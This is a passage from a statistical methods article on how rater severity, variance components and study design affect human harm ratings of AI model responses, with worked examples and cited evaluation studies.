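Rater severity accounts for 13% of the total variance for stories and 8% for emails. The rater variance is nearly the same in both columns, so the difference comes almost entirely from the other components. With only two raters, neither percentage is reliable. When the same two people scored narrower qualities such as language use, the estimated rater variance ranged from zero to 0.051.

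Estimating the components is called a G study (for generalizability). The evaluator can then use them in a D study (for decision), which predicts how reliable the scores would be with other numbers of tasks and raters. For $n_t$ tasks and $n_r$ raters, the generalizability coefficient is

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{st}^2}{n_t} + \dfrac{\sigma_{sr}^2}{n_r} + \dfrac{\sigma_{str,e}^2}{n_t n_r}}$$

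where *s* stands for students. With two story tasks and two raters it is 0.755. This is a consistency measure, like the consistency form of the ICC, so it ignores severity. The corresponding agreement measure, the dependability coefficient, adds the task, rater and task-by-rater components to the denominator after dividing them in the same way. It comes to only 0.61 for the same stories. For raters A, B and C, the mean of all three ratings has a consistency of 0.67 and an agreement of 0.47, compared with 0.40 and 0.23 for a single rating.

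Under the theory, the evaluator must also decide which facets are fixed and which are random. A facet is fixed if the conditions in the study are the only ones of interest, and random if they are a sample from a larger set. Song and colleagues found that with one rater and one story task, reliability is 0.75 if that task is the only one of interest, but 0.57 if it represents all the story tasks the examiners could have set. For emails the figures are 0.85 and 0.54. A safety evaluator has to make the same choice about prompts. If the claim is about how a model responds to attacks in general, the prompts are a sample, and a reliability figure that treats them as fixed will be too high.

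### When raters grade only some of the items

The hand calculation needs a complete grid of ratings. In most real projects each person grades only part of the material, and researchers fit a crossed random-effects model instead:

$$x_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + e_{ij}, \qquad a_i \sim N(0, \sigma_a^2), \quad b_j \sim N(0, \sigma_b^2), \quad e_{ij} \sim N(0, \sigma_e^2)$$

This is the additive model plus the assumption that the effects are normally distributed. Software searches for the three variances that make the observed ratings most probable, using whichever ratings exist. The usual method, restricted maximum likelihood, gives the same estimates as the analysis of variance when the grid is complete and none of those estimates is negative.

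Müller and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to 1,053 ratings of film-recommendation dialogues. Each of the 117 usable submissions rated nine dialogues, and each dialogue received four to eight ratings. The ICCs ranged from 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed to 0.30 for accuracy and satisfaction, so raters and the residual together accounted for 70% to 88% of the variance. The paper doesn't report the two separately, so it's unclear how much of the disagreement a correction for rater severity would remove.

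The model also estimates each person's severity, and it discounts estimates that rest on little evidence. If rater *j* has graded *n* items in a complete grid, the estimate is

$$\hat{b}_j = \frac{n\sigma_b^2}{n\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,(\bar{x}_j - \bar{x})$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the rater's mean and $\bar{x}$ the overall mean. For C, with four ratings and the components above, the fraction is 0.83, so the estimated severity is +0.83 instead of +1. With 100 ratings it would be 0.99. Statisticians call this shrinkage. It guards against treating someone as a harsh grader on the strength of a few unusual items.

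### Ordered scales

The models so far, like the ICC, treat a harm rating as a number with equal steps. Few harm scales are designed that way, and a scale on which most responses score 1 also violates the assumption of normal remainders. A cumulative-link mixed model uses only the order of the ratings:

$$\log\frac{P(x_{ij} > k)}{P(x_{ij} \le k)} = a_i + b_j - \tau_k$$

The left side is the log-odds that rater *j* scores item *i* above category *k*. Under the model, the rater forms an impression of harm on a continuous latent scale and reports a 1 if the impression falls below the threshold $\tau_1$, a 2 if it falls between $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, and so on. A five-point scale has four thresholds, and we estimate the distances between them from the data. The item and rater effects are normally distributed, as before.

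The latent scale is unobserved, so it has no natural unit. The model sets one by giving the remainder a standard logistic distribution, whose variance is always π²/3, or about 3.29, whatever the data. A rater variance on the latent scale is therefore meaningful only relative to 3.29, and it is a mistake to compare it with a variance in rating points.

The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, compares neighbouring categories instead:

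$$\log\frac{P(x_{ij} = k)}{P(x_{ij} = k-1)} = \theta_i + \lambda_j - \delta_k$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the item's harmfulness, $\lambda_j$ is the rater's severity, and $\delta_k$ is the difficulty of moving up from category *k* − 1 to *k*. A rater with a severity of 0.7 has about twice the usual odds of choosing a 4 over a 3, and of choosing a 3 over a 2. Further facets, such as the criterion, add terms to the sum.

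Researchers typically use the Rasch model to measure individual raters. It provides an estimate of each rater's severity with a standard error, an estimate of each item's harmfulness adjusted for who graded it, and fit statistics that flag raters whose ratings are more erratic than the model predicts. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used it to correct ratings of machine-written summaries. The basic model has no variance component for raters, because it estimates each rater's severity $\lambda_j$ separately and makes no assumption about how severity is distributed in the population. It also assumes that all raters distinguish harmful from harmless items equally sharply.

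Treating the severities as random effects adds the missing component. Yang, Wang and Zhai (2025) did this in *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge*, with answers from 187 science teachers who had watched three classroom videos. Three trained people, a machine-learning system and GPT-4 each scored every answer as 0 or 1. The rater variance was 0.249 for answers about the pupils' thinking and 6.343 for answers about how the teacher in the video responded to pupils. When the fixed 3.29 is added to the other components, raters account for about 2% of the total variance on the first task and 38% on the second. Yang and colleagues attribute the increase to the second task being more open to interpretation. GPT-4's unusual leniency on that task also contributed, so the 38% isn't an estimate for human raters.

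### Bayesian multilevel models

A Bayesian multilevel model can use any of these equations. It gives each unknown, including the variances, a prior distribution, which represents how plausible different values were before the study. Combining the priors with the data gives a posterior distribution, from which the evaluator gets an estimate and a range for each unknown.

A prior helps most when there are few raters. On a five-point scale, for example, the standard deviation of rater severity can't be 6 points, and a prior can rule that out. With three raters, the resulting interval is narrower and more sensible than one based on the ratings alone, though much of the information in it comes from the prior. The analysis is worth repeating with a different reasonable prior. If the estimated rater variance changes a lot, the ratings contain little evidence about it.

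The other attraction is that the model can describe raters in more detail. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed about 101,000 judgements of 1,340 chatbot conversations by 252 people, with "safe", "unsure" and "unsafe" as ordered categories. Their simplest model has an effect for each rater and each conversation, which together account for about 59% of the variance on the latent scale. A more elaborate version, with demographic terms left out here, amounts to

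$$y^*_{ij} = a_i + b_j + (\beta + s_j)\,w_i + e_{ij}$$

where $y^*_{ij}$ is the rater's latent impression and $w_i$ is an expert's grade of how harmful the conversation is. (The published model allows the steps between the expert's grades to differ in size.) The coefficient β is the average effect of a more harmful conversation, and $s_j$ is how far rater *j* departs from that average. Two people can then have the same overall severity while one of them separates mild from extreme conversations much more sharply.

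### What the data must contain

No model can recover information that the project didn't collect.

| To estimate | The evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| Item variance | Two or more raters on many of the items |
| Rater severity | A lasting identifier for each rater, and shared items that link all the raters |
| Variance of severity among raters | The same, with many more than three raters |
| Raters' harshness towards particular models | Several responses from each model, graded by the same raters |
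| Rater-by-item interaction, apart from change over time | Repeat ratings of the same items by the same people |

Rater identifiers are easy to lose when a contractor delivers a spreadsheet with columns called "rating 1", "rating 2" and "rating 3". Without them, the evaluator can only separate the variance between items from all other variance combined. For A, B and C, the variance within items is then (8 + 4)/8 = 1.5, the item variance is (2 − 1.5)/3 = 0.167, and the ICC is 0.10 instead of 0.23. The item variance drops from 0.444 because the calculation treats rater severity as noise in the item means, although in a crossed design it affects every item equally. Identifiers must also stay the same between batches. If a platform gives raters new identifiers each week, one strict rater will appear to be several.

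Repeat ratings make it possible to split the remainder. The model becomes

$$x_{ijt} = \mu + a_i + b_j + (ab)_{ij} + e_{ijt}$$

where *t* is the occasion, $(ab)_{ij}$ is rater *j*'s lasting view of item *i*, and $e_{ijt}$ is whatever changes from one occasion to the next. Suppose that A, B and C grade the four responses again a week later, and that four of the twelve ratings move by a point, two up and two down. The average squared change is 4/12 = 0.333. Half of that, 0.167, is the variance of a single rating over time, because both the old and the new rating contribute to the change. Of the remainder variance of 0.667, about 0.5 would then be lasting disagreement and 0.167 would be inconsistency. If C's ratings had all fallen by a point instead, the cause would be a shift in C's severity, and the model would need another term for it.

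Studies of human graders seldom include enough repeated ratings to separate stable disagreement from inconsistency, but language models can grade the same material many times. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score 977 essays three times each. Differences in the models' overall severity accounted for 16.7% of the variance, disagreement about particular essays for 14.3%, and variation between repeated scores for 7.8%. With only one score per model and essay, the last two could not have been separated, and the study could not have shown that about two thirds of their combined 22% was stable. Much of the variation between repeats came from a setting that makes the models' outputs more random, so these proportions should not be applied to human graders.

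### A large study of harm ratings

Few safety studies publish a variance component for human raters, but *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* does. Researchers at Appen, a data-labelling company, released it in February 2026. A team of 26 people wrote 726 prompts intended to provoke harmful responses. Half the prompts were text-only and half included an image. The researchers sent every prompt to four models in phase 1 and to their successors in phase 2, which gave 2,904 responses per phase. Raters scored the harm in each response from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had produced it.

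The design is unusually dense, with each phase almost or entirely crossed. In phase 1, 17 raters produced 47,408 ratings, or about 16 per response. People who had also written prompts did not grade the responses to them. In phase 2, 12 raters produced 34,848 ratings, or exactly 12 per response. The phases appear to have no raters in common, since a related analysis of the same data counts 29 people, the sum of the two groups. Comparisons between the old and new models therefore depend on two different groups of raters, and have standard errors several times larger than comparisons within phase 1.

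The researchers fitted one mixed model to all 82,256 ratings, with random effects for prompts and raters. The estimated variance was 2.32 for prompts and 0.36 for raters. With the fixed residual of 3.29, the total is 5.97, so prompts account for about 39% of the latent variance and rater severity for about 6%. These percentages leave out the differences between models, which the researchers handled separately.

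Even a 6% share can affect a harm rate considerably. A variance of 0.36 is a standard deviation of 0.6 on the log-odds scale. If a typical rater has a 10% chance of scoring a response above a cut-off, the chance is 17% for a rater one standard deviation stricter and 6% for one equally more lenient. The estimated gap between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on prompts with images is also about 0.6. In a nested design, an ordinary difference in severity between raters could have hidden that gap or doubled it.

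There are several reasons to treat the components as approximate. The researchers report that the fitting procedure did not fully converge. It stopped with a gradient of 0.704 rather than close to zero, so the best-fitting values may be somewhat different. The paper also describes the model inconsistently, as a cumulative-link model of the five-point ratings in the main text and as a binomial model of whether an attack succeeded in the appendix. The residual is 3.29 and the shares are the same under either model, but the shares would refer to how harmful a response is under the first and whether it is harmful at all under the second. Even without these problems, 29 raters would leave a 95% interval of roughly 0.23 to 0.66 for the rater variance, or 4% to a little over 10% of the total.

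The remaining 55% is the residual, which mixes real differences between responses with disagreement among raters. The statistical model has one effect per prompt, shared by the responses of all eight AI models, and no effect for individual responses. If one AI model gives an unexpectedly dangerous answer to a prompt that usually elicits harmless ones, a dozen or more raters may all score it highly, and this shared reaction ends up in the residual. The statistical model also has no rater-by-prompt term, although every rater graded at least four responses to nearly every prompt and the data could have supported one. The 6% measures only differences in raters' overall severity, so it doesn't show that they agreed on the remaining 94%.

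### Why the rater share varies so much

| Study | Raters | What they graded | Share due to rater severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* | 29 people | Harm of AI responses | 6% (latent scale) |
| Song and colleagues (essays) | 2 people | Stories; emails | 13%; 8% |
| Yang and colleagues | 3 people, 2 machines | Teachers' answers, two tasks | 2%; 38% (latent scale) |
| Sunkavalli | 12 language models | Essays | 17% |
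| Raters A, B and C | 3 hypothetical people | Harm of AI responses | 43% |

The raters' share of the variance depends on how much the items differ, because the total includes the differences between items. If A, B and C graded a more varied set of responses, with an item variance of 4 instead of 0.444, their share would fall from 43% to 15% without any change in their severity. Alpha falls when harm is rare for the same reason, since the items then differ less. In phase 2 of the Appen study, the same 12 people had an alpha of 0.91 on Qwen Omni, where 8.7% of ratings were "extremely harmful", and 0.28 on GPT-5, where 1.4% were, though the study's treatment of refusals may explain some of the gap. A study should therefore publish the variances as well as the percentages.

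The task and the raters' training also affect how much raters differ. Sunkavalli examined four sets of English essays in which two trained human raters scored each essay. The two raters' average scores differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range, which would be at most 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 5. People who grade harm often have less training and a rubric that leaves more to their judgement.

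Some projects remove disagreement before they measure it. In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2025) had nine trained raters score code that language models had written for the statistics package SAS. The rater variance was 0.0014 and the residual variance was 2.8027, a rater share of 0.05%, which they take as evidence of high consistency. However, quality controllers had already reviewed the scores and resolved inconsistencies. The analysis also included no term for differences among the 207 programming tasks, so the large differences between easy and hard tasks went into the residual and made the rater share even smaller. The result suggests that raters differed little in severity in the final scores, but it doesn't show how often they disagreed on a particular piece of code.

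Screening out raters can have the same effect. Homan and colleagues excluded 31 people as unreliable, and one of the warning signs that prompted a manual check was unusually frequent disagreement with other raters. Removing careless raters improves the labels, but removing people for unusual views makes the rater variance smaller than it is among the people the evaluator might have hired. A study that screens its raters should report the variance components with and without the people it excluded.

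## Comparing models: error bars and how many raters and items to use

If model Y has a higher mean harm rating than model X, the gap could be due to chance. Evaluators usually assess this with the standard error, which is how much an estimate would typically vary if they repeated the study with new items and new raters. A common mistake is to calculate it as if every rating were independent. Ratings by the same person share that person's severity, so this calculation makes the standard error too small, and in a large study it can be off by a factor of ten.

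### The standard error of a mean rating

Suppose that N items each get K ratings, and that R different raters share the work equally. Under the additive model, the mean of all the ratings is

$$\bar{x} = \mu + \bar{a} + \bar{b} + \bar{e}$$

This contains the average of N item effects, the average of R rater effects and the average of N × K remainders. Averaging *n* independent effects divides their variance by *n*, and the variances of independent terms add up, so

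$$\text{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{NK}$$

The standard error is the square root of the variance of the mean score. For raters A, B and C, the variance components are 0.444 for items, 0.833 for raters and 0.667 for the remainder. With four items and three raters, the standard error is 0.67 points. If the evaluator treats the 12 ratings as independent, the standard error is their standard deviation divided by √12, or 0.37 points.

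| Design | Item term | Rater term | Remainder term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 responses, 3 raters | 0.111 | 0.278 | 0.056 | 0.67 |
| 40 responses, 3 raters | 0.011 | 0.278 | 0.006 | 0.54 |
| 4 responses, 30 raters | 0.111 | 0.028 | 0.006 | 0.38 |

The last two designs both use 120 ratings. Ten times as many raters nearly halve the standard error, while ten times as many responses barely reduce it. Adding responses leaves the rater term at 0.278, so even with unlimited responses the standard error can't fall below 0.53.

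The mistake gets worse as the evaluation grows. With the same components, 1,000 responses, three ratings per response and ten raters in total, the correct standard error is 0.29, while the one that assumes independence is 0.025. An evaluator using the smaller figure would report a mean of 3.00 ± 0.05, even though a different team of ten could easily produce 2.7 or 3.3.

The formula treats both the items and the raters as samples. The item term drops out if the claim is only about these 1,000 responses, and the rater term drops out if the claim is only about the opinions of these ten people. Few published harm rates are stated as applying only to the raters who took part.

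R is the number of different people, not the number of ratings per item, and it overstates the effective number of raters if a few people do most of the work. With unequal workloads, the rater term becomes $\sigma_b^2 \sum_j w_j^2$, where $w_j$ is rater *j*'s share of the ratings. If one of ten raters does half the work and the other nine split the rest equally, this term is as large as it would be with 3.6 equally busy raters. Crowdsourcing platforms that let people take as many tasks as they like tend to produce unequal workloads.

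### Using the same raters for both models

A comparison of two models can be much more precise than either model's mean score, because graders' severity cancels out when the same people grade both. The effect of a prompt that tends to elicit harmful answers also cancels out if both models receive it. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) recommends testing models on the same items for this reason, even in a scheme that devotes more of the evaluation effort to the better models.

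What remains is the part of each effect that differs between the models. In the notation of generalizability theory, with models *m*, prompts *p* and raters *r*, the variance of the difference between two models' means is

$$\text{Var}(D) = 2\left(\frac{\sigma_{mp}^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{mr}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{mpr,e}^2}{NK}\right)$$

if the same raters grade both models' responses to the same prompts. With R different raters for each model, it is

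$$\text{Var}(D) = 2\left(\frac{\sigma_{mp}^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_{mr}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{pr}^2 + \sigma_{mpr,e}^2}{NK}\right)$$

The rater-by-model variance $\sigma_{mr}^2$ appears in both. It is large if, for example, some raters dislike a model's preachy refusals and others don't mind them. Neither using the same raters nor adding prompts removes this source of error. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found that a person's severity varied from one summarising system to another, which suggests that this variance isn't always negligible.

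An easy way to allow for it is to calculate the gap separately for each rater. If responses 1 and 2 came from model X and responses 3 and 4 from model Y, the gaps are 1, 2 and 0 points for A, B and C. Their mean is 1 and their standard deviation is 1, so the standard error is 1/√3, or 0.58. With only three raters, the 95% interval runs from −1.5 to 3.5, so other raters might not find Y's two responses more harmful than X's. If three new people had graded Y, differences in rater severity alone would have contributed a standard error of 0.75.

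The best evidence for pairing comes from machine translation. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) used nearly 140,000 ratings in which professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems. Three raters had graded every system's translation of each document. The researchers drew subsets of these ratings to simulate many smaller studies, then checked how often two of them agreed. Two studies agreed only if the second put every pair of systems that differed significantly in the first in the same order.

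Giving all the translations of a document to the same rater made the English–German rankings about twice as stable as assigning translations without restriction. Giving each rater the same number of translations from every system, but not necessarily of the same documents, also helped a great deal, though generally less. This weaker rule cancels the effect of a rater's overall severity but not the effect of a dislike of a particular kind of text.

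Riley and colleagues also tried to correct for differences between raters after grading by z-scoring, which subtracts each rater's mean and divides by that rater's standard deviation. This made rankings more stable, especially when the studies had not paired the translations, but they recommend it only weakly because it adds little to a well-designed study. Z-scoring can't fix a fully nested design. If rater C grades only model X and rater A grades only model Y, both models get a mean of exactly zero, which erases any real difference between them. Z-scoring also removes the information needed to report a harm rate.

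A rater's severity cancels exactly from a comparison between models only on the scale where severity is additive. Suppose a typical rater judges 10% of one model's responses harmful and 20% of another's. A rater who is stricter by 0.6 on the log-odds scale would judge 17% and 31% harmful, and a rater who is more lenient by the same amount would judge 6% and 12% harmful. All three raters agree on the order of the models and on the odds ratio, but the gap ranges from 6 to 14 percentage points, so a team that ranks models reliably can still be wrong about how much safer one is than another.

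### What separate groups of raters cost

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* shows how changing raters can make model comparisons less precise in a real safety evaluation. In the first phase, 17 people graded the older AI models, and in the second, 12 people graded their successors. The analysis compares every model with GPT-4o on the log-odds scale. The standard errors are 0.06 or 0.07 for the three other models in the first phase and 0.23 or 0.24 for the four models in the second, although each of those four received more than 8,700 ratings.

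The paper doesn't explain the difference, but its rater variance of 0.36 almost exactly predicts it. If the two groups have no members in common, the standard error from severity alone is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.36}{17} + \frac{0.36}{12}} = 0.23$$

This explanation is an inference that depends on the two phases having separate groups of raters. The study's count of 29 participants suggests they did, and so does the size of the errors, because severity would have contributed only about 0.09 if all twelve second-phase raters had also worked on the first phase. The refusal analysis is also consistent with the explanation. Its raters have a standard deviation of 0.77, which predicts an error of 0.29 between phases, the same as the reported error for Qwen Omni. The errors for the other new models are larger, as expected for models that seldom refused.

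The change of raters affects some of the paper's conclusions about whether models became safer. For prompts with images, GPT-5 scores 1.42 higher than GPT-4o, about six standard errors, so different raters are unlikely to explain the difference. The text-only results are less certain because their standard error is at least 0.23. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 0.23 higher than its predecessor, which is at most one standard error, and Pixtral Large scores 0.42 lower than its predecessor, which is less than two. Both changes would have looked conclusive with a standard error of 0.06 or 0.07.

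More prompts would not have helped, because the 0.23 does not depend on the number of prompts. The researchers could instead have mixed some of the older models' responses into the second phase, so that the same twelve people graded both generations. Two hundred old responses would have added 2,400 ratings, about 7% of the second phase's total. An organisation that tracks its models over several years can do this routinely by keeping a fixed set of old responses for every new team to grade.

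The error bars within a phase are probably too small as well. The analysis has no rater-by-model term, so it ignores differences among raters in the gap they see between two models. If that gap had a standard deviation of 0.3 across raters, an error bar of 0.06 would become 0.09. The analysis also has no term for individual responses, so it treats the 16 or so ratings of one surprising answer as 16 independent pieces of evidence about the model.

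### Resampling raters as well as items

The formulas work only for simple averages and require estimates of the variance components. For other results, such as a majority-vote harm rate, evaluators can use the bootstrap, which resamples the data to create many artificial datasets and uses the spread of results across them as the standard error. This standard error is correct only if the resampling draws whole raters as well as whole items.

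Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, compare three ways of doing this.

1. Where everyone has graded everything, the program draws a set of items and, separately, a set of raters. It then fills the artificial dataset with the ratings that those raters gave those items. A strict rater who is drawn twice counts twice on every item.
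2. The program draws a set of items and then, for each item, makes a fresh draw from the people who graded it. This works for data with gaps, but it breaks the link between one person's ratings of different items.
3. Where fixed groups of raters have graded separate batches, the program draws batches, then items within each batch, then raters from the batch's group. The drawn raters apply to every item drawn from that batch, so their severity carries over from one item to the next.

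For the mean of the small table, we can calculate exactly the standard error that unlimited bootstrap repetitions would give. Drawing whole raters gives 0.61, drawing raters afresh for each item gives 0.46, and drawing from the 12 ratings individually gives 0.35. The first is closest to the 0.67 from the formula, but slightly below it because a bootstrap understates variation when there are only three raters and four items to draw from.

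Pandita and colleagues applied the three methods to a different kind of comparison, in which models label content and are scored against human reference labels. They simulated a case with a known right answer. The program draws a reference panel from a real dataset, then draws model A's answers from the same human ratings, so that A behaves like another panel of people. It creates model B the same way, but randomly changes a fraction of B's answers, 30% in the main results. It then scores both models against the reference panel and records how far A is ahead.

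After 1,000 repetitions, the program creates a comparison set by shuffling the answers of A and B together, so that neither model is better. The p-value is the proportion of leads in the shuffled set that exceed those in the real one. Since A really is better, a good test should give a low p-value once there are enough ratings.

On the DICES-350 conversations, with 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the score, the p-value was 0.019 when the program drew raters afresh for each item and 0.045 when it drew whole raters, both below the usual 0.05 threshold. When B differed from A in only 20% of its answers, the difference became significant at 25,000 ratings with fresh draws, but with whole raters it was not significant at any number of ratings up to 50,000.

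A dataset of toxic comments graded in batches of 20 gave a similar result. Keeping each batch's raters together raised the budget needed for significance from 500 ratings to 2,500 for accuracy and several other scores, and from 500 to 1,000 for some others. The study tested only certain budgets, and none between 1,000 and 2,500, so the apparent fivefold increase could be anywhere from about twofold to tenfold. Each published p-value is also the lowest of those obtained with several different numbers of ratings per item, so all of them are somewhat too low.

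Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three methods suits designs where raters overlap irregularly. A mixed model with rater effects is the better choice for such data.

### More items or more ratings per item?

With a fixed budget, collecting more ratings per item means grading fewer items. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about which is better, largely because they use the ratings for different purposes.

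For a mean score, the formula settles the matter. If the total number of ratings is fixed at B, the number of items is B/K, and the variance becomes

$$\frac{K\sigma_a^2}{B} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{B}$$

Only the first term depends on K, and it is smallest with one rating per item. The next table applies this to 1,200 ratings, using the components from the small table.

| Items | Ratings per item | Different raters | Standard error |
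|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1 | 12 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 12 | 12 | 0.27 |
| 1,200 | 1 | 48 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 12 | 48 | 0.15 |

Using more items reduces the error only slightly here, while spreading the same work over four times as many raters halves it. The choice between more items and more ratings per item matters more in a paired comparison, where rater severity cancels out and the other terms make up more of the total.

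Riley and colleagues compared studies that had one rating per translation with studies that had two ratings per translation but half as many documents. The single-rated studies consistently gave more stable rankings. The researchers caution that their raters were trained professionals, that they considered only rankings, and that other tasks may have a different balance of errors.

The same argument applies to comparing two harm classifiers against human labels. Suppose a single rating is right 80% of the time. A majority of three is then right about 90% of the time if the raters' errors are independent. When the classifiers are about equally good, the evidence from each item is proportional to (2*q* − 1)², where *q* is the accuracy of the label. This is 0.36 for one rating and 0.63 for three, so tripling the number of ratings per item less than doubles the evidence from each item. This assumes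 that wrong labels favour neither classifier. Neither extra ratings nor extra items remove a bias that raters share.

An evaluator who wants to measure disagreement itself needs several ratings per item. If raters unanimously consider half the responses in one set harmful and the other half harmless, but divide equally on every response in another set, one rating per response produces identical data for the two sets, with half the ratings "harmful". A second rating begins to separate them, because pairs of raters always agree in the first set and agree only half the time in the second. Estimating the share of people who consider each response harmful takes many more ratings. If the true share is 30%, the standard error of the estimate is 20 percentage points with five raters, 9 with 25 and 5 with 100.

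The strongest claims for more ratings per item come from research of this kind. Pandita and colleagues summarise two earlier studies by members of their team. *How Many Ratings per Item Are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) found on seven datasets that, for models that predict numerical scores, adding ratings per item often did more for significance than adding items. *Forest vs Tree* (2026) found the same on five datasets of categorical ratings. A budget of 1,000 ratings or fewer could be enough if each item had more than ten ratings, and metrics that compare whole distributions of answers benefited most.

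Their later results partly support the idea that the goal explains the dispute. On the toxic comments, with each batch's raters kept together, one rating per item was best for accuracy, precision, recall and F1, which all depend on the most popular label. For three scores that compare distributions, the best number was 10, 20 or 40 ratings per item.

On DICES-350, however, 40 ratings per item were best even for accuracy. This may be because more raters were available. When the researchers cut DICES-350 down to five raters, its results resembled those for the toxic comments, where few people had graded each item. Drawing 40 ratings from five people mostly repeats the same ratings, so the toxicity data can't show how much 40 separate opinions would help. The simulation also gives each model as many answers per item as there are human ratings, so increasing K makes the models' answers steadier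 too. An evaluator wouldn't get that benefit from buying more human ratings alone.

Even when the goal is to capture the spread of opinion, each further rating of the same item adds less information than the one before. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) measured this on three collections of dialogue in which three people had labelled the emotion in each turn. It predicted one person's label from the others' labels. Learning a first label reduced the prediction error 2.6 to 3.1 times as much as learning a second. Giving extra ratings to selected items, instead of the same number to each, improved forecasts of the next turn's labels in two of the collections but not in the third, where it was hard to predict which items would benefit.

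Ranking systems takes less data than scoring them precisely. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) collected over 120,000 comparisons of text-to-speech systems from more than 1,900 people and checked how small a sample could reproduce the full ranking. About 100 raters were enough for a rank correlation of 0.95 with seven systems, and about 200 with five. With 200 raters, about 1,000 sentences were enough for five or seven systems, and 500 for three. At those sizes, the confidence intervals were still around 20 points wide on the leaderboard's scale, while the second and third systems were only 5 points apart.

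Surprisingly, seven systems need fewer raters than five, possibly because of the threshold. If two neighbours swap places, the rank correlation is 0.96 with seven systems and 0.90 with five, so the same mistake passes with seven and fails with five. Rank correlation is a poor target for a safety evaluation when the decision depends on one particular pair of models.

### From a pilot to a final design

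Planning an evaluation starts with the result it has to support and the smallest difference that would affect a decision. When comparing two models, a common rule is to keep the standard error of the difference at or below that smallest difference divided by 2.8. A real difference of that size will then be statistically significant about 80% of the time. For example, if a difference of 0.28 points on the harm scale would change the decision, the standard error should be at most 0.10, which is a variance of at most 0.01.

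The next step is a pilot in which the same people grade both models' responses to the same prompts, each with a lasting identifier. Suppose the pilot gives a variance of 0.30 for model by prompt, 0.04 for rater by model and 0.60 for the remainder. It is best to choose the number of raters, R, first, because adding prompts does not reduce the rater term. In the formula for paired grading, that term is 2 × 0.04/R, which is already 0.01 with eight raters, so the plan needs at least nine.

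With 16 raters, the rater term is 0.005, which leaves 0.005 for everything else. With one rating per response, the evaluator needs 2 × (0.30 + 0.60)/0.005 = 360 prompts, or 720 ratings for the two models together, so each rater grades 45 responses. With three ratings per response, the evaluator needs only 200 prompts but 1,200 ratings. The single-rated design is cheaper unless new prompts are expensive to write.

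Using different raters for each model would require far more people. If the variance of severity is 0.25, the rater term becomes 2 × 0.29/R, and the evaluator would need more than 58 raters per model before considering any other source of error.

A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of the rater-by-model variance. With 12 pilot raters, the true standard deviation could be about 1.7 times the estimate, which would make the variance 0.116 instead of 0.04. That would require at least 24 raters, so 16 may be too few. Apart from training, adding a few more raters usually costs little if the total number of ratings stays the same.

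If the evaluation also needs a dependable score for each response, for example to decide which ones to fix, the evaluator must set K separately. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average of *k* ratings from the reliability $\rho_1$ of one:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho_1}{1 + (k-1)\rho_1} \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{\rho_k(1-\rho_1)}{\rho_1(1-\rho_k)}$$

The number of ratings needed depends heavily on which form of the intraclass correlation is used for $\rho_1$. A, B and C have a single-rating reliability of 0.40 for consistency and 0.23 for agreement. If the same people grade everything and only the order of the responses matters, the consistency form applies, and the evaluator needs five ratings per response to reach a reliability of 0.75. If different people grade different responses, the agreement form applies, and the evaluator needs 11.

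*PainterBench* (Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender, 2026) used this method to plan 72,000 ratings of drawings, most of which were made by language models. Crowd workers rated how creative and how recognizable each drawing was, and the target reliability was 0.75. A pilot with 30 drawings gave a single-rating reliability of 0.33 for creativity and 0.42 for recognizability, which called for seven and five raters per drawing. Because estimates from such a small pilot could easily be misleading, the paper instead used the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for each, 0.21 and 0.29. These values called for 12 and eight raters, and the study collected 12 ratings per drawing on each question.

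In the full study, the average of 12 creativity ratings had a reliability of 0.80, below the 0.85 that the pilot's central estimate had predicted. This implies a reliability of about 0.25 for a single rating. With seven raters per drawing instead of 12, the reliability would have been roughly 0.70 and the study would have missed its target. The comparison with the pilot is approximate because the final figure measures consistency, while the pilot's figure counted differences in raters' severity as error.

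Assigning the work well adds no expense. Each rater should receive all the models' responses to a given prompt, in random order and without the models' names, and raters should have roughly equal workloads. Riley and colleagues also recommend equal workloads, although their evidence is mixed. Equal workloads made the English–German rankings more stable, but the English–Chinese rankings were more stable when a few people did most of the rating. Those raters tended to agree about the systems overall while disagreeing about individual documents, so one person's view of a large sample was more repeatable than several people's views of small ones. The researchers recognise that a repeatable ranking is not necessarily correct. A team dominated by one person also gives little protection against that person's biases.

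Even when most responses get a single rating, all raters should grade a few of the same responses, so that the evaluator can compare the raters and estimate how harshly each one grades. The evaluator should also choose how to calculate the standard error before collecting the data. If the final analysis ignores who gave each rating, the extra raters will still make the result more accurate, but the published error bars will not reflect that gain in accuracy.

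## How harm ratings depend on who the rater is

Adding raters makes an average more precise, but the average still describes the kind of people who did the rating. For example, adding a thousand young American crowd workers mostly improves the estimate of what that group thinks. To find out how much a rater's background matters, researchers have asked people from different backgrounds to judge the same material.

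### The DICES conversations

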